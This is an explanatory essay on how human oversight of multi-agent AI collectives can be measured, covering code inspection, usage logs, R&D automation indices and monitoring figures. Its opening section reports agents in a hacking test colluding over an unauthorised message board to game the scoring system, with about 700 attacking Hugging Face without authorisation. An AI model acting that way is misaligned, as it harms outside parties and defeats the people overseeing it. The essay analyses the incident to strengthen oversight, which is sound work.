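In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

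*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. They worked together for days on ways to make the test's scoring system accept results they hadn't earned. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's report puts the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. The noze article also gives a total of more than 70,000 messages.

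These agents had not been told to look for wrongdoing by other agents and had no power to block it, so the incident doesn't show how often an agent assigned to review others would have approved the attack. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out of the attack don't show that review works either, because declining to join an attack is different from stopping it.

The incident does show that having many agents is not a safeguard in itself. Most of the 1,200 agents joined in, and too few objected to keep the rest in line. They came from the same developer and had the same test to pass, so they had similar incentives to get the scoring system to accept their results. Two reviewers that gain from the same outcome as the coders could likewise fail together, even if their technical mistakes were unrelated.

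It also shows that separation between agents can fail. The environments were designed to keep the agents apart, so an assessor who relied on the design would have described them as 1,200 independent systems. A company that claims its reviewers work independently of its coders should check what messages pass between them.

### What better reviewers would settle

Part of the dispute over AI review is factual, and better reviewers could settle it. Critics of the functional view can currently say that AI reviewers share the coders' blind spots, favour similar models and sometimes approve work without checking it. These criticisms would be much weaker if the company's reviewers caught nearly all the realistic faults it planted in code and plans over several months. Supporters of the functional view could then place the ten agents without escalation at Level 4 with some confidence.

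Evidence comparing AI checkers with human approvers exists only for single commands. An AI checker did much better than typical human approvers in a study by the company that sells the checker. The result also casts doubt on ratings that count human approvals. A collective has a human reach of 100% if a person must approve every command, but testers in that role stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven.

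However, a reviewer can only be accurate relative to a standard that somebody has set. Even if the ten agents' reviewers enforced the company's rules perfectly, they couldn't settle whether an account unused for a month should count as inactive, because the rules don't cover it and the company's managers might disagree. Whoever decides that question has authority over the collective. If the planner decides it, the agents have that authority, and improving the reviewers won't transfer it to a person.

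Auto mode's classifier decides whether an action is acceptable partly by checking whether the user authorised it. This gets harder when one agent passes work to another, because the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they were a user's. A task that no person asked for would look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. In the ten-agent collective, the human says little beyond the overall goal, so there would be little to compare the day's 1,000 actions with in a similar check. If two agents answered only to each other, there would be no user instructions to compare their actions with.

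People sometimes keep a decision for themselves even when they have no complaint about the AI's accuracy. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve messages to other people. He doesn't like Claude acting on his behalf with them, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't change that.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole, since components that each work as designed can still cause an accident together. It also argues that news of such problems must reach someone able to act on them. For now, AI reviewers should probably check the ten agents' commands, a task that tires people quickly, while the human approves the planner's plans and any change to the review rules. The human would make far fewer decisions than someone who approved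 every command, but would have much more control over what the collective does.

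## Whether human involvement in a collective can be measured

A company can say that a human approves the planner's plans while the agents check everything else. An assessor has to find out whether this is true, because all four approaches to rating a collective depend on it. An assessor who counts AI review as oversight still needs to know whether a person can change the reviewers' rules, and one who rates each agent against its own supervisor needs to know which supervisors are people. Assisted evaluations test how much help an agent needs, so they don't show how much it gets once deployed.

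An assessor could instead read the collective's code, study records of its use, or ask the company to rate its own work.

### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues score a system from its code without running it, which is inexpensive and prevents the agents from doing damage during the assessment. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions a system can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, whether they consult a human, and how well someone can observe them.

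Three researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen and then agreed on a class for each. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
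| Interaction between agents | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Consulting a human | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues regard as substantial. Whether an application consults a human was one of the easier attributes to score consistently, and seven of the ten applications were classed as never consulting a user.

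Human involvement is easier to measure in AutoGen because it has a setting for it. A developer can set each agent to ask for human input after every step ("always"), to run until someone tells it to stop, or never to wait for a person. But the setting doesn't show what people do. An agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay without a person's response if the developer has given it an automatic reply.

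Cihon and colleagues warn that one agent may talk to a human while running many sub-agents that get no direct human input. An assessor who finds a place in the code where a human is involved could then overlook the sub-agents, even if they do most of the work.

Two of the rated applications show how hard it is to score systems whose sub-agents differ in human involvement. Dream Team develops software, and GraphRAG_Ollama reasons from data. In both, one sub-agent needs a human, as a fallback or as the main input, and the sub-agents that carry out the work run without one. Under the scoring rules, this mixture should put both systems in the middle class. Yet Dream Team is in the class that never consults a user, and GraphRAG_Ollama is in the class that always does. Perhaps the human matters more in one application than in the other, but an assessor who saw only the two classes would not know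 how similar the designs are.

The ten software agents would have mixed settings too, since only the release agent turns to a person. They would be in the middle class whether the release agent referred 5 or 500 cases a day to that person. Cihon and colleagues raise the related question of whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

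A system's code is better evidence of what people can't do than of what they do. If no agent ever waits for a person, nobody approves anything in advance. If the coding agents have permission to edit the reviewing agents' instructions, an assessor can see that in the code before any coding agent has made an edit.

### Looking for humans in usage logs

Logs show what happened, not just what the developer's code allowed for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code and from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. For the API analysis, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message to another agent. It had Claude judge each call from its context, including the accompanying instructions and conversation.

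About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

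Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. Its researchers checked Claude's judgments by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering it, for example when an agent is moderating a person's post.

If Claude misses hardly any humans, the effect of these false detections is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the true share of calls with a human, and *f* the share of the remaining calls in which Claude wrongly sees one. The share that Claude reports is then:

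*h* + *f*(1 − *h*)

The study's main text gives no value for *f*, but the true share depends heavily on it.

| False detections (*f*) | True share if Claude reports 73% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 30% | 61% |
| 50% | 46% |

The upper bound covers only involvement that Claude could have seen. A customer's staff might later review an agent's work in their own system, and Anthropic acknowledges that it would miss this.

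The 73% is also a share of calls, not deployments, so agents that make many calls count for more. Suppose nine small agents make 10 calls each with a person present, and one collective makes 1,000 calls without one. People take part in nine of the ten deployments but only 8% of the calls.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, because it is the company's own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

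Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. An assessor would therefore find that human involvement falls over time if they counted approvals, but rises if they counted interruptions.

Neither count measures oversight very well. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. The records also predate auto mode, so an assessor repeating the count today would have to separate a person's approvals from the classifier's.

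Anthropic also measures how long Claude works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that sub-agents tend to shorten turns, because more work happens at once. If ten agents finish in six minutes what one agent would have done in an hour, the group looks less autonomous on this measure, even though human involvement has not increased.

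### Messages that look as if a person sent them

Anthropic can't reliably group separate requests into sessions outside its own products. Each request comes from a customer's program, and Anthropic sees little of how the customer has arranged its agents. If the ten software agents ran through the API, Anthropic could examine one coder's tool call but couldn't reliably connect it to the planner that assigned the task or the reviewer that later checked the change.

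Joining the requests together would still not show who sent each message. In auto mode, an agent that takes over work from another receives its instructions as if they came from a user. The planner's messages could reach a coder in the same way, and anyone reading only the coder's side would see what looks like a user asking for a change, answering questions and accepting the result.

The way such systems pass messages suggests, but doesn't establish, that Claude could easily count a human who isn't there. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes made mistakes in detecting humans, but it doesn't mention this cause or estimate how often it occurs.

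If the inference is right, false detections are most common in collectives, where agents send one another most of the messages. In the worst case, all 1,000 actions the ten agents take each day would seem to have a human in the loop, although a human decided only 5. Conversely, the API records might contain no trace of the human's involvement if the human decides those 5 cases in a separate ticketing system.

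### What it means for Claude to "lead"

A company that runs its own agents can find out which requests belong together. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed metrics for AI laboratories. They argued that the existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far real research has been automated or whether people can still oversee it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own research.

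Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. For the first of these it created the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0 to AL5. These are the levels that matter here:

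| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement |
| AL3 | AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Given only a general instruction, AI does most of the task itself under human supervision |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved |

In August 2026, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It was at AL3 or above for more than 90%, so AL3 work, which is done under close human direction, still made up at least 64%. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

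Anthropic made these ratings itself, using its own models, from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The records are also uneven evidence of supervision, because a researcher who carefully reads a result and accepts it may leave no message, just like one who never opened it.

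Claude may therefore have had a supervisor when it "leads", but the term doesn't show how closely anyone supervised or how many agents shared a task. The ten software agents would probably be at AL4. If the company removed escalation, they would stay at AL4 as long as reading reports counts as supervising, but they would move from Level 4 to Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

People can't closely supervise most individual agent decisions at Anthropic's scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, day and night. A person following four of them would face a new decision about every 20 seconds.

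Software does most of this checking. Mint reports that every action passes through an online monitor before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

Those 50 reviews come after the agents have acted, so they don't raise human reach, though they may lead people to change the rules. Researchers presumably also correct the agents they start, but neither the 26% nor the monitoring figures measure how often they do.

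An assessor who used a profile could give Anthropic a high score for coverage by AI review but would have to leave the score for human reach blank. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code. A retrospective test found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

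### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to counting what people do. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine tasks its researchers gave to coding agents from January to July, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, over half involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

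This figure counts whole tasks, each of which may contain many actions. If 100 tasks take 200 actions each, and a person steps in once during 55 of them, human involvement is 55% by task but less than 0.3% by action. The figure also counts a small clarification the same as a correction that prevented the task from failing, and it does not show whether anyone was watching the tasks in which no one intervened.

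Anthropic has a similar count for its own staff, whose interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per Claude Code session to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Anthropic reports an average per session and the other laboratory reports a share of successful tasks, so the figures can't show which company's people were more involved.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its count of researchers who run four or more agents at once includes sub-agents that the researchers' own agents started. Including them seems right for measuring activity, but a researcher may know a good deal about the four agents she started and nothing about the twenty sub-agents those four started.

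### What a record of a collective would have to contain

These methods would give very different results for an ordinary day of the ten agents' work. Suppose the day's 1,000 actions belong to 50 tasks, and the 5 escalated cases each come from a different task.

| Method | Result for the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the code | Middle class |
| Judging isolated actions from logs | Anything up to 100%, depending on how often an agent's message passes for a person's |
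| Rating the work as the R&D Automation Index does | AL4 |
| Counting tasks with an intervention | 10% |

To find the true figure of 0.5%, the company needs a record of every consequential action. To interpret that figure, an assessor also has to know who sent the messages that led to each action, who could have stopped it, and whether they had time to.

The system that delivers a message should record whether a person or an agent sent it, because the text alone may not reveal this. It should also record what prompted the message, so that an assessor can trace a coder's task back to the planner and then to the human's goal. A shared identifier for the collective would connect its members even if they ran on models from different companies. Account names aren't enough to identify the sender, because the human might let an assistant agent answer the release agent's questions from his own account.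 The record would then show him deciding cases that no person had read.

The company can partly work out who could have stopped an action by checking the company's code and permissions. It should distinguish people whose refusal would have blocked that one action from people who could only switch off the whole collective, since few managers will halt ten agents over one doubtful change. The record also has to keep the permissions as they stood at the time, in a form the agents can't edit.

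Time is harder to measure. The record needs to show when a person could first see the action, when it took effect, when it could no longer be undone, and what else that person had to do. Someone who has *T* minutes for oversight and needs *m* minutes to judge an action can examine at most *T*/*m* actions. At two minutes each, a person could judge 240 of the ten agents' 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, so if the company claimed that its human had time to judge all of them, it would be wrong about at least 760.

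Two entries from the ten agents' record might look like this:

| | Routine change | Escalated change |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Planner, working towards the human's goal | Planner, working towards the human's goal |
| Who approved it | A reviewer agent | A reviewer agent, then the human |
| Whose refusal would have blocked it | The reviewer's | The reviewer's or the human's |
| When the human could see it | 6:00 p.m., in the daily report | 10:05 a.m. |
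| When it took effect | 10:15 a.m. | 10:40 a.m., after the human agreed |
| Whether the human had time to stop it | No | Yes, 35 minutes |

Anthropic already assesses its automated monitors by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The same three figures for people would be more useful to someone rating a collective's autonomy: how many actions a person could see, how soon they could see them, and how many were referred to them for a decision.

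Even a perfect record would show only who had the chance to stop an action. A person who approves by reflex can leave the same entry as one who thought hard about it. In Anthropic's auto mode study, most of the testers approved a dangerous command.

An outsider should check the record too, because the company has an interest in the result. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Such checks can be hard to make public. In a separate review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

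Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That defence is weaker for records of oversight, because a company could publish the share of its agents' actions that a person had time to stop without revealing what those actions were for.
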